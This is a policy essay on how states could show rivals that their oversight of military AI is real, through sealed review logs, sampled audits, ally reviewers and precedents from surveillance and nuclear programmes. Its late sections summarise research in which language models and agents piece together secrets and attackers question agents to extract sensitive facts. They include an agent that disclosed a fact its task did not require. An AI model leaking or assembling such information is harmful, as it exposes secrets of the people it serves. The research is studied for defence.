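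An ally can host a weapon's test without reviewing the owner's oversight of it. Suppose the munition's owner hired a snowy range in Norway, and Norwegian staff saw the munition turn towards a tractor. They would learn about the fault, but they would need the approval file to find out whether the owner's officials had known about it when they approved the weapon. There is no publicly established case of one ally formally reviewing another's oversight of military AI.

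China would have reason to doubt a favourable review by Norway, since Norway and the ally it reviewed depend on each other and both want to reassure China. But Norway would also have reasons to be strict. Its troops might fight beside the munition, its farmers' tractors might be mistaken for targets, and its opposition politicians would be eager to expose a careless review. Suppose Norway would endorse real oversight 90 per cent of the time and sham oversight 60 per cent of the time. If China began 50 per cent confident that the oversight was real, an endorsement would raise its confidence to only 60 per cent, while a refusal would lower it to 20. These figures are invented, but an ally's criticism will almost always be more informative than its praise.

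Norway would probably complain in private, where China would not hear it. If Norway had to publish its verdict by a fixed date, China would notice if nothing appeared. If Norway's army refused to exercise near the munition until the owner had released new software, China might also be able to see that the army had stayed away and later returned.

Because allies and rivals worry about different failures, the reviewers should answer a list of questions that China has seen beforehand.

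A country outside the alliance might be a more convincing reviewer. Finland and Sweden were not yet in NATO when they appeared on the 2021 list, so a state need not be a treaty ally to have a test agreement with the United States. But Washington might refuse to show such a country an approval file.

### How to seal a review log

Auditors and allies both depend on files that the ministry could rewrite before showing them. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this. It uses the same kind of digital fingerprint that could seal a test standard or a list of planted faults. For a log of 1,024 reviews, it would work as follows.

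1. The review office writes one record for each review and adds a long random number to it.
2. A computer turns each record, with its random number, into a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same one.
3. The computer joins the fingerprints in pairs and takes a fingerprint of each pair. This leaves 512, then 256, and after ten rounds just one.
4. The state publishes that last fingerprint and the number of records, for example in a UN document that it can't withdraw.
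5. Months later, an auditor asks for record 317. The office hands over the record, its random number, and the ten other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. If the result matches, this is the record the office sealed.

The random numbers prevent the auditor from testing a guess at the text of a neighbouring record against one of the ten fingerprints, so she learns nothing about the records she has not opened. The public learns only how many records there are. If the office published a new fingerprint after every review, an enemy could follow the pace of weapons development, so it should publish on a fixed schedule.

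The rival can take part without seeing the records. Once the state has published the fingerprint, the rival could choose by number which records to open, so the state could not steer the auditor towards its best work. The cleared auditor would read those records and report how many were defective.

Sealing would be most valuable after an accident. If the munition hit a border post in June, the ministry could not secretly rewrite the review it had sealed in March. The auditor could open the review and report whether the approval had followed the rules.

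### What 59 records can reveal

Suppose 5 per cent of the 1,024 records are defective, which is about 51. A defect might be an approval that an official signed before the trials had finished. If the auditor opens 59 records at random, the chance that she misses every defective one is:

(973/1024) × (972/1023) × … × (915/966) ≈ 0.045

She therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The remaining 965 records stay closed, even to her.

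The method is much worse at finding rare exceptions. If only ten records were defective, 59 draws would find at least one about 45 per cent of the time. With only one defective record, the chance would be about 6 per cent, and the auditor would have to open 973 records to raise it to 95 per cent. A random sample would therefore be unlikely to expose a state that had improperly approved just one very dangerous weapon.

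The ministry could also dilute the log by adding reviews of harmless systems. If it added 1,024 flawless reviews of office software, the same 59 draws would have only a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 51 defects, so the auditor should sample weapons reviews separately.

A sealed log contains only the reviews that someone recorded. Suppose testers found the tractor fault, and their commander told them to fix the software and start again without writing anything down. Or suppose a battalion loaded version 6 without any review. The auditor could open all 1,024 records, find nothing wrong with them and miss both events. A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a record since the office sealed it, but not that the record was true at the time.

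To find missing records, the auditor has to start with evidence outside the log. She could check whether the software versions at a depot appear in the log, as in a floor-to-book test, or compare the log with bills for test ranges. If the office had also sealed each test plan before the trials, she could look for plans without results. Interviews might uncover the commander's order, since the testers would remember it. For each of these checks, she still needs to know which depot, range or unit to visit.

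### Proofs that disclose only the answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further than a commitment by letting the state prove a statement about its sealed records without opening any of them, even to an auditor. The state could prove, for example, that every approval date in the log is later than the date of the last trial. A rival could check the proof by computer and would learn only that the statement was true of the log. This is practical for dates and counts, but proving how a large image-recognition program performed on thousands of photographs would take far more computing.

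A secure chip might be an alternative for complicated tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described running a model in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the rival gets the result of a test without seeing the model. They expected minimal versions soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

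In a later study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are no more optimistic about how soon the technology will be ready. They describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They conclude that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until research has made substantial progress, and that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack. The human methods could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

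These proposals barely cover the munition. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that states might verify, but they consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Training a very large model for headquarters software might qualify, but the munition's recognition program and most of its updates could be far too small.

Even a perfect test in a data centre would not show what is in the depot, and the yes-or-no devices for warheads have the same limitation. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code in a protected chip during testing and in use, to establish that the model tested is the model in use. For the munition, every round would need such a chip, and the rival would have to trust whoever made it. For the next few years, the most practical combination is probably a sealed log and a human auditor who opens part of it.

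### Capture, espionage and a shortage of experts

Auditors may come to sympathise with the people they examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the standard of independence for an accountant, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

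METR's willingness to publish awkward findings partly answers the charge of sympathy, but not the point about revocation. A state could make revocation harder by appointing its auditors for fixed terms set by law, although Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general showed that a president may ignore such a law. Money can also compromise an auditor. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying one of its four evaluators, Goodfire, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A military auditor might similarly hope for a job with the munition's manufacturer. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a ministry could ban its auditors from working for arms companies for several years.

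The auditors would be an attractive target for foreign spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The safeguards METR (2026) describes include six levels of confidentiality, mock questioning to teach new staff to deflect sensitive questions, and rules that let only the researchers evaluating a secret model see what it produces.

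A stricter ministry could make auditors work in its own secure rooms and take out only a signed statement, but they would still remember what they had read. Someone who had read the fault reports for every autonomous weapon would be more valuable to a spy than any single tester. Assigning each auditor only a few weapons to review would limit what any one of them could reveal, but the auditors might then not notice that a weapon had moved from one programme to another just before its review.

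Suitable auditors are also scarce. A single evaluator, METR, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first inside assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one main question about one company. At that rate, auditing each of the 173 systems that the Pentagon's testing office oversaw in 2025 would take about 100 people a year. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

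Neutral experts on military AI are even scarcer, because most people learn the subject by working for a military. A state could reduce the number it needs by dividing the work. Ordinary auditors can check dates and signatures and look for missing trials in a random sample of records. AI specialists would then only have to judge whether the trials were demanding enough. The rival could reserve its objections for the choice of those specialists.

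## Precedents from surveillance and nuclear programmes

States have already asked outsiders to rely on the state's own oversight of secret programmes. The United States has done so for its surveillance of foreigners' data and for its nuclear-powered warships, and Britain has done so for the safety of its nuclear submarines and weapons. Outsiders had to judge the oversight mainly from documents, and they could also take useful measurements of their own only for the American warships.

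### American surveillance and European data

Companies can send personal data freely from the European Union to another country only if the European Commission decides that the country protects the data adequately. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 was based on claims by the United States that its intelligence agencies would collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and that American institutions would check those agencies.

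The United States disclosed the rules and institutions that govern its surveillance, but not the surveillance itself. Executive Order 14086, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2022, limits collection and lets Europeans complain. The Data Protection Review Court can examine secret files about a complaint, but it sends the same reply whether it found no violation or ordered a remedy. When the European Commission approved data transfers to the United States, it also relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-seat American agency whose members can read classified files. The order encourages the board to review the complaints system each year and certify publicly whether it is working as intended, much as an auditor with security clearance might do for military AI.

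The Commission accepted these arrangements in July 2023. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier frameworks, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

In January 2025, the month he dismissed the inspectors general, Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. The executive order did not change, so a European who read only the published rules would not have noticed that the board had lost its quorum.

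Philippe Latombe, a French politician, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, but the court refused on 3 September 2025. According to King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025), the General Court confirmed that American data protection was adequate when the Commission adopted its decision, and stressed that the review court can examine surveillance after the fact. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the EU's highest court had previously judged such decisions by the situation at the time of the appeal. The General Court looked at the situation in 2023 instead, so it could disregard what had happened to the board.

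Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
- The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law".
- American agencies do not need approval from a court or other authority before they collect data in bulk.
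- The president can secretly update the rules on bulk collection.

The last ground resembles the worry that secret rules might override Directive 3000.09.

It is unclear whether the European Court of Justice has ruled on the appeal, or whether the board has regained a quorum. In comments published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Theodore Christakis expected the court to find the appeal inadmissible because nothing distinguishes Latombe from millions of other users, but another contributor thought the judges would be eager to consider the merits. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The Commission could also suspend or repeal it without a court ruling.

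A certificate of military oversight would have no such courts behind it. Europe could also threaten to stop the data transfers, which would hurt American companies. China has no comparable way to make the United States keep a watchdog in place. Review after the fact is also more useful for surveillance, because an agency can delete data it should not have collected, but an army cannot undo a strike by the loitering munition on a border post.

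Even so, a receiving state could avoid the General Court's problem with dates by insisting that a certificate lapse automatically if the watchdog it names loses its quorum.

### Nuclear-powered warships in Japanese harbours

In October 2005, the United States announced that it would replace the USS Kitty Hawk, a conventionally powered aircraft carrier based at Yokosuka, near Tokyo, with a nuclear-powered one. Local people were worried, and the mayor, Ryoichi Kabaya, raised the matter with Japan's foreign minister in March 2006. The United States replied with a ten-page paper, the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, in which it claimed that in more than 50 years these ships had never had a reactor accident or released radioactivity that hurt human health or marine life.

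| Subject | What the fact sheet released | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The largest naval reactors have less than a fifth of the power of a large commercial plant, and those on carriers average under 15 per cent of full power | The exact power of any reactor |
| Fuel | It is solid metal and withstands shocks of more than 50 times the force of gravity | Its composition and layout |
| Discharges | All the ships and their support facilities together release less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore | Figures for individual ships |
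| Accidents | Any need for protective action would stay within the American bases | The studies behind this conclusion |
| Outside review | Two American nuclear safety bodies reviewed each design and found no undue risk to the public | Their reports |

Most of these figures are upper or lower limits, which hide the exact values but still support an argument. A reactor with a fifth of a commercial reactor's power, running at 15 per cent of full power, produces about 3 per cent as much energy. Crews normally shut the reactor down soon after mooring, and many of the most harmful radioactive products then decay quickly. The fact sheet concludes that the radioactivity available for release from a moored warship is less than about one per cent of that from a typical commercial plant. A Japanese engineer could follow this reasoning without learning the reactor's design, but would have to trust the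 figures.

The Japanese government accepted the assurances on 17 April 2006, but it had needed little persuading. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Record of Discussion* (2006), the foreign minister, Taro Aso, says that Japan had "consistently held the view" that visiting ships were safe, and that the fact sheet confirmed it. The mayor's reaction is better evidence that the fact sheet was persuasive. He was impressed by it and leaning towards dropping his objections, according to an Agence France-Presse report in DefenceTalk's *Japanese city could accept US nuclear ship* (2006).

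Japan could also check part of the claim. The US Navy samples water, sediment and marine life every three months at Yokosuka, Sasebo and Nakagusuku Bay in Okinawa, and reports the results to Japan each year. According to the fact sheet, Japan has taken similar samples of its own since 1964, with comparable results. Japanese scientists could therefore look for signs of a leak in the harbour without boarding the ship.

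On 14 September 2006, five months after the fact sheet appeared, Japan's science ministry detected cobalt-58 and cobalt-60 in seawater samples taken near the submarine USS Honolulu as it left Yokosuka, according to an editorial in Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Both isotopes can form when metal worn from a reactor's pipes passes the fuel. The fact sheet had said that American policy prohibited ships from discharging radioactive liquids within 12 miles of land, so residents could reasonably ask where the cobalt came from. However, the fact sheet had also acknowledged very small releases near the shore, and the finding did not disprove the claim that no release had ever hurt anyone.

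A year later, Japan Press Weekly's *Japan secretly agreed to not measure radiation near U.S. nuclear-powered warships* (2007) reported that Japan had secretly agreed in 1971 not to monitor radiation in the air within 50 metres of the ships, on grounds of military secrecy. The publication is partisan, but its account rests on declassified American documents that the researcher Shoji Niihara had made public. The United States may have legitimately feared that close readings would reveal something about the reactors, and the agreement as reported did not cover water samples. But the limit would have done less damage if both governments had announced it at the start, instead of leaving a critic to find it in an archive 36 years later.

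The US Navy went ahead with basing the USS George Washington at Yokosuka. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, safety was local residents' biggest concern when the ship was deployed, so the fact sheet had evidently not reassured everyone.

A reactor is much easier to monitor from outside than the munition. A small leak may contaminate the water long before a serious accident, but outsiders can't detect that software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles until it attacks one. The ships also had a long record. If they really had no accidents in 5,700 reactor-years, the calculation used earlier for clean trials gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate of about one per 1,900 reactor-years, assuming that the reactors were similar enough to count together. A new version of the munition's software has no such record. Japan was also an ally that wanted the carrier, and China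 would be less willing to trust the United States.

### Britain's nuclear safety reports

Britain exempts its military nuclear programme from some civilian safety laws but promises safety results at least as good as those laws require, as far as reasonably practicable. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, an office inside the Ministry of Defence, checks whether the programme meets that standard for submarine reactors and nuclear weapons.

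For ten years, the ministry released the regulator's annual reports under freedom of information law. The last one released, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DNSR Annual Report 2014/2015* (2016), judged safety satisfactory overall but called the shortage of qualified staff "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety". It gave each major problem a priority from 1 to 3 and listed the regulator's work that year, including 58 planned inspections, 63 reviews of safety documents and 13 assessments of emergency exercises.

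The reports were often critical. The Ferret's *'Devastating' nuclear accident risks kept under wraps* says that the reports for 2005 to 2015 highlighted "regulatory risks" 86 times and rated 13 of them high priority.

On 25 September 2017, Julian Kelly, the ministry's director general for nuclear matters, sent the defence secretary a submission on withholding the next report. The Ministry of Defence (2023) later released parts of it. Kelly warned that hostile states could combine unclassified facts to infer more secret information, and argued that regulators would be more candid if they did not have to write for the public. The attached draft of the arguments for and against included the concession that publication "would demonstrate the rigor" of the regulators' work, so officials knew that withholding the report would provide less assurance.

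The decision to withhold the nuclear regulator's report became public on 13 October 2017. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2015 to March 2016* (2017) came with a notice that the regulator's report was "redacted in full" because its release could affect national security. In a parliamentary answer, the Ministry of Defence said it would not publish the 2016–17 report either.

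Peter Burt, a researcher and campaigner, took the case to an information tribunal, which held hearings in December 2019, partly in private and without him. The First-tier Tribunal's judgment, *Ministry of Defence;Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021), issued on 2 July, upheld the ministry's case on national security, defence and international relations, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Witholding information concerning the UK's nuclear capability* explains. The ministry had by then stopped relying on the argument about candour.

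Judge Chris Hughes gave two main reasons why the reports were no longer safe to publish. Russia had become more aggressive, and new reports would discuss the planned Dreadnought submarines, about which foreign states presumably knew less. He acknowledged that the tribunal had heard no evidence of a hostile state using the old reports. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the civilian regulator, had privately told the ministry that it disagreed with the decision to stop publishing.

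Shortly before the hearing, the ministry released four pages of the withheld 2015–16 report. In the previous year's report, the regulator had said it had enough resources for all its responsibilities. The new extract showed that it had been too short-staffed to complete all its "essential tasks", according to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*. The ministry may have stopped publishing to hide bad news, but the timing doesn't prove this, since it had published plenty of bad news before.

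The ministry later withheld other information too. In 2018, it still outlined some radiation incidents at Faslane, the submarine base in Scotland. In early 2026, the UK Information Commissioner supported the ministry's refusal to describe six later incidents, give the average length of submarine patrols or say how many submariners had left for personal reasons. The Ferret's *Trident problems hidden in 'more volatile world'* covers all three decisions.

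Some disclosure continues. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) publicly rates the safety of the army, navy and air force, but gives the Defence Nuclear Organisation's rating only at a higher classification. It does mention ageing infrastructure and staff shortages at the nuclear bases. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also still publishes quarterly reports on one site, such as its *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2026).

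A merger may reopen the question of how much to publish. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* describes a plan to merge the defence regulator with the civilian one, initially by autumn 2026, though it is unclear whether this has happened. The civilian regulator's earlier objection suggests that it might favour publishing more, but the UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* promises "appropriate national security safeguards".

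The British reports, unlike a certificate, were for ministers and the public rather than a foreign government. Submarines also serve for decades, so a weakness described in an old report may still be useful to an enemy, whereas an army might replace the munition's software within months. The nuclear regulator could also base its requirements on those of civilian nuclear licences. Military AI has no civilian standard of similar maturity, so a foreign reader would learn less from a count of 58 inspections about how demanding they were.

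### What outsiders could measure

Japan was in the strongest position because it controlled the laboratories that analysed its own samples. Europe could read the American rules but could not observe an agency searching its files. Observers in Scotland could sometimes time a submarine's patrol by watching it leave and return. HMS Vanguard, for example, returned to Faslane on 18 April 2026 after 205 days at sea, and the prime minister was there to welcome it. Outsiders could therefore partly estimate the average patrol length that the ministry was refusing to publish, although official figures for ten years would be more useful to an enemy than scattered sightings.

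A state with military AI could demonstrate functions that a rival can observe without seeing the software. For example, it could announce that it will launch ten munitions over its own territory and recall them all, within range of the rival's radar, so that the rival could see whether they turned back. This would test only the recall function, not whether the software can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. As with the stand-in warhead exercises, the rival also could not know whether the munitions in the depots were the same as those launched. A cautious state might also worry about showing the rival how its munitions appear on radar.

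### When a state takes disclosure back

Britain could stop publishing new reports, but it could not take back those already public, just as the Pentagon could not take back its old test reports. The United States weakened oversight of its surveillance without withdrawing any document. Japan's sampling was harder for the United States to reverse, because restricting it required Japan's agreement.

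The effect of a reversal on trust is hard to measure. Campaigners condemned Britain's secrecy, but many already opposed its nuclear weapons, and their reaction does not show what Russia or Britain's allies concluded. The Ministry of Defence said in another parliamentary answer that ministers still received independent assessments. That may well be true, but outsiders can no longer check it against the regulator's words.

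Suppose ten years of candid reports have made a foreign government 80 per cent confident that a state's oversight is real. If a state with real oversight has a 10 per cent chance of stopping publication in a given year, and a state whose oversight has become a sham has a 30 per cent chance, stopping lowers that confidence to 57 per cent. A crisis also gives states with real oversight good reason to become more secretive. If it raises the chances to 40 and 60 per cent, stopping lowers confidence only to 73 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a state withdrawing a report should explain what has changed, preferably by pointing to something the foreign government can see for itself, as the tribunal did with Russia's behaviour.

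A state could also decide in advance which disclosures it would continue in a crisis. Britain's regulator might have kept publishing the number of inspections and the priority of each broad problem, while moving the details into a secret report. For military AI, a short yearly statement of that kind would be less informative than a full report, but the state would be less likely to withdraw it when a rival most needed reassurance.

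## How harmless disclosures combine to reveal capabilities

Britain withheld its nuclear regulator's reports partly because it feared the *mosaic effect*, in which someone infers a secret by combining pieces of information that are each harmless. A state that attaches ten documents to a certificate has to consider this effect even if officials have redacted each one, because checking each document separately doesn't show what they reveal together.

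### The mosaic argument in American law

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets American officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that qualifies as secret and that no single item reveals. For example, an army could publish a list of depots and a list of delivery dates but classify the table that matches them. An enemy might still work out the matches from the two published lists. Specialists disagree about when to classify such collections, according to a guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

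Training slides from the Department of Justice treat the mosaic theory as a separate case, in which the missing information is already public. In their example, an official has a log of tracking numbers that include dates and abbreviated place names. The log isn't secret, even as a whole, but a reader might work out something secret by combining it with public information. The agency may then withhold the log when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

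Courts have mostly accepted this argument. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* traces it to a 1980 appeals court decision. It also describes a ruling on the CIA's budget that matters for any yearly report. The judge deferred to the agency's view that the figure, added to what was already public, would give adversaries "too much trend information". The department's current guide cites the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *CIA v. Sims*, which reasoned that intelligence officials, unlike judges, can see "the whole picture".

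Judges have set some limits. The FBI wanted to withhold all records from the past 25 years that showed how it had processed requests for investigative files. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this policy as too sweeping, according to its later opinion in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017). The judge then allowed the FBI to withhold such records case by case, where a skilled requester could use them to build a mosaic (FOIA Advisor, 2017).

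A court can also combine public statements to reject a government's claim of secrecy. In 2013, the CIA was refusing to say whether it had any interest in drone strikes. An appeals court considered public statements by the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director. No single statement had explicitly confirmed the agency's interest, but the court found that together they made the refusal implausible.

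Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepted that the theory is essentially valid but argued that agencies apply it in ways that nobody can falsify. To disprove a mosaic claim, a requester would need to know both the secret and what the adversary already has. Almost any fact might be useful when combined with another, so an agency could use the argument to withhold almost anything. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly noted that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that governments usually offer it as an argument.

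The courts still ask only whether an agency's explanation for withholding information is "logical" or "plausible". A mosaic claim, which holds that harmless disclosures could be combined to reveal a secret, is nearly always plausible.

### Four documents about one munition

Suppose the imaginary loitering munition has not yet entered service, and four offices each publish something harmless.

- The review office reports how many autonomous weapons it reviewed that year. The answer is one.
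- The testing office lists the conditions of that year's trials of autonomous weapons: clear weather, jamming, snow, and a second series in snow.
- The auditor remarks that an autonomous weapon is seven months late because engineers had to retrain its software after trials.
- The defence budget, which the legislature passed before the delay, has a line for a new autonomous weapon, with first deliveries in September 2027.

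An enemy analyst would start with the number of weapons, because if the state has only one of this kind, all four documents are about it. Adding seven months to September 2027 gives April 2028, so the army will probably go through the winter without the munition. The retraining also suggests that there was a second series in snow because the first went badly. The analyst can't tell whether the retraining worked or whether tractors were the problem, but he knows which weakness to look for.

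The auditor's remark is the best evidence in the four documents that the checks find faults, though an official who read them one at a time would probably object to it because a seven-month delay looks bad. The state would give up the least by omitting only the exact count. If the review office reported "fewer than ten" instead, the analyst could no longer assume that the documents concerned the same weapon.

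Suppose he thought there were five autonomous weapons, and that each of the other three documents was equally likely to be about any of them. The chance that the audit and the budget line concerned the same weapon would then be 20 per cent, and the chance for the audit and the test list would be the same. The chance that the audit, the budget line and the test list all concerned the same weapon would be only 4 per cent.

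| What the state omits | What the analyst infers about the date | What he infers about the weakness | What the receiving state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact count | Little, since the delay may belong to another weapon | Little, since the retraining may too | Almost nothing |
| The second series in snow | April 2028 | Nothing about snow | A sign that testers went back to a problem |
| The auditor's remark | September 2027, which is wrong | Snow is suspect, but a storm could explain the repeat | The best evidence that checks find faults |
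| The delivery month | No date | Snow | Nothing about oversight |

This works only if nothing else links the documents. If the audit and the budget both called the weapon a loitering munition, the analyst could match them without the count. The review office would also need to use ranges every year, because switching from exact numbers to a range just as the first weapon arrived would itself be a clue.

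### What experiments show about language models

Around 1980, long before language models existed, the FBI tested the mosaic effect using documents it had already released, according to MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, a request for FBI records. The bureau concluded that a reader could combine innocuous details to expose an informant. The evidence is hard to examine. In a later dispute over FBI records on the mosaic theory, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), an appeals court found that the bureau had not adequately explained why it considered some files irrelevant or destroyed.

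More recent experiments have used companies and private individuals instead of weapons. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) created 16 imaginary firms, each with a set of private facts and 18 months of public records. He then asked two versions of his own software and four language models 128 questions about each firm that a competitor or spy might ask, such as whether it was about to be sold.

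For 56 of the 128 questions, no reader gave a correct answer for any firm. The most successful language model, Mistral Medium 3.5, got 212 of 1,842 answers right. A program that ignored the records and always guessed the most common answer got 479 right, partly because the models could decline to answer. Many of the models' correct answers were also little better than guesses. When Mistral gave a correct answer with an accurate quotation, the quotation established the answer only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

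The models did much better when the records stated the answers in plain prose. When Al Ameen added 64 articles stating 363 of the private facts, Gemini's correct answers rose from 55 to 254. This shows that models can find a stated fact in a long record, which is easier than inferring one from fragments. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results probably underestimate what an intelligence service could do.

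Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used more capable AI agents to uncover a different kind of secret, people's identities. They gave an agent with web access descriptions of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, with the identifying details removed. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent), and when it named someone, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous people.

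Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and that the main change is the lower cost. A major power could always assign good analysts to a rival's most important weapons, so cheap inference increases the risk most for minor systems and old reports, which previously weren't worth a week of an analyst's time.

A model can also combine facts when nobody has asked it to. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests this with ordinary tasks in which an agent has to consult several sources, each containing a fragment of a sensitive fact that the task doesn't require. In one example, GPT-5.4 completed the task without disclosing the fact, while the older Qwen3-32B put the fragments together and reported it. If a ministry used an agent to draft its yearly oversight report from several databases, the report could disclose a sensitive fact that an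 enemy would otherwise have to infer.

### Why stored documents become more revealing

Rivals can keep improving the tools they use to read what a state has already published. Daley argues that a state must therefore consider what an adversary may infer from stored data with future systems. In a small example from Al Ameen's results, adding the latest of his six readers reduced the number of questions that no reader could answer from 61 to 56, although the records had not changed.

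The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. An archive of 200 documents contains about 1.3 million sets of three. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each set would need more than a century of working time. Analysts follow hunches instead, so they miss connections that nobody suspects. Software can search far more widely and repeat the search whenever a new document appears.

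Public records that no official thinks of as disclosures can supply some of the information that, when combined, reveals a capability. Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity, and public logs list the addresses that those certificates cover. Al Ameen found from these logs that the software company Palantir had 38 numbered addresses of one type in October 2023 and 483 in August 2026. He interprets these figures as counts of deployments. A defence contractor might similarly reveal the growth of a project that its customer had never announced.

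Old reports are less useful to an enemy once engineers have fixed the weaknesses they describe, but they can also reveal habits that the army still has. If the archive showed that each of the last five autonomous weapons reached troops about a year after its second series of trials, an enemy could predict when the sixth would arrive. Before releasing old reports, a ministry should therefore check what they reveal about its usual timetable as well as about the weapons.

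### A check before release

Military security staff have long used a similar method. Al Ameen cites an audit of routine flight filings, which had let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. Changes to the filings cut that share to one in twenty. States could check disclosures about military AI in a similar way.

1. *List what is already public.* The list should include budgets, audits, speeches, contractors' job advertisements and satellite pictures, as well as the ministry's own documents. For a weapon that has fought, it should also include photographs of wreckage.
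2. *Name the secrets.* Officials write down exactly what they want to protect, such as the month in which the first battalion will receive the munition, or the weather in which it finds the fewest vehicles. "Anything about performance" would be too vague to test.
3. *Have a separate team try to infer them.* The team gets the public list, the draft disclosure and the best available AI models, but no secret files. Some members work without the draft, and someone outside the team marks the answers.
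4. *Change the draft.* If the team succeeds, officials remove, round, delay or merge items until it fails.
5. *Record the release.* The final text goes into a running account of what every agency has published, which becomes the starting point for the next check.

In step 3, the members who work without the draft show how much of the team's success comes from guessing or older documents. Suppose ten analysts try to name the month of the munition's first delivery without seeing the draft, and one gets it right. If seven of another ten get it right with the draft, the draft has made a large difference. If the two groups do equally well, withholding the draft would protect almost nothing.

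For the munition, step 4 might mean leaving the words "second series" out of the test list, or giving the count as a range. The auditor could mention the delay only after the weapon had arrived, which would hide the delivery date but might still reveal the weakness in snow. The review office could count autonomous weapons together with other guided weapons, but readers would then learn less about the oversight of AI.

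Vague but true wording may work as well as deletion. Al Ameen tried to hide 188 facts in his firms' records by replacing each with a less precise statement, such as "senior governance" instead of "board of directors". The four language models could no longer recover any of the facts, and the replacements changed 40 per cent fewer characters than deleting the sentences would have. Adding harmless sentences without changing the original did not help. But the test was easy because each fact appeared in only one place. If an enemy could infer the delivery date from either of two sets of documents, the ministry would have to change both.

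Readers may also notice that a ministry has altered its disclosures. Al Ameen recounts that investors once estimated a retailer's sales from its order numbers, and that when the company began to skip numbers, outsiders noticed. A ministry should therefore choose a format that it can keep for years, and repeat the check with a team that knows it has altered the draft.

### Keeping one account across agencies

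The running account is necessary because the budget office, the testers and the auditors each see only their own disclosures. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied a similar problem with AI agents. Each agent held a table of harmless facts, and an attacker questioned the agents in turn to infer something sensitive. Across 119 scenarios, two of the models they tested blocked 31 to 39 per cent of the sensitive questions when each agent decided alone. The same models blocked 86 to 90 per cent when the agents shared a record of earlier questions and answers and any one of them could refuse.

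With the shared record, attempts to combine facts for harmless purposes succeeded slightly less often, 66 to 70 per cent of the time compared with 64 to 76 per cent when the agents decided alone. Another method, in which each agent tried to guess what the questioner was planning, blocked up to 97 per cent of the sensitive questions but reduced the harmless successes to between 53 and 62 per cent. The exact figures would not apply to government offices, because the experiment used AI agents and Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in advance. But the experiment supports giving the budget office a way to see what the testers have released.

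Copying the single-agent veto would be a mistake because it would let any office block an audit that embarrassed it. Instead, an agency should be able to delay a release for a short, fixed period, such as 14 days, after which it would have to take its objection to someone independent. Auditors and legislators could consult the account before they publish, but the ministry should not control their decisions.

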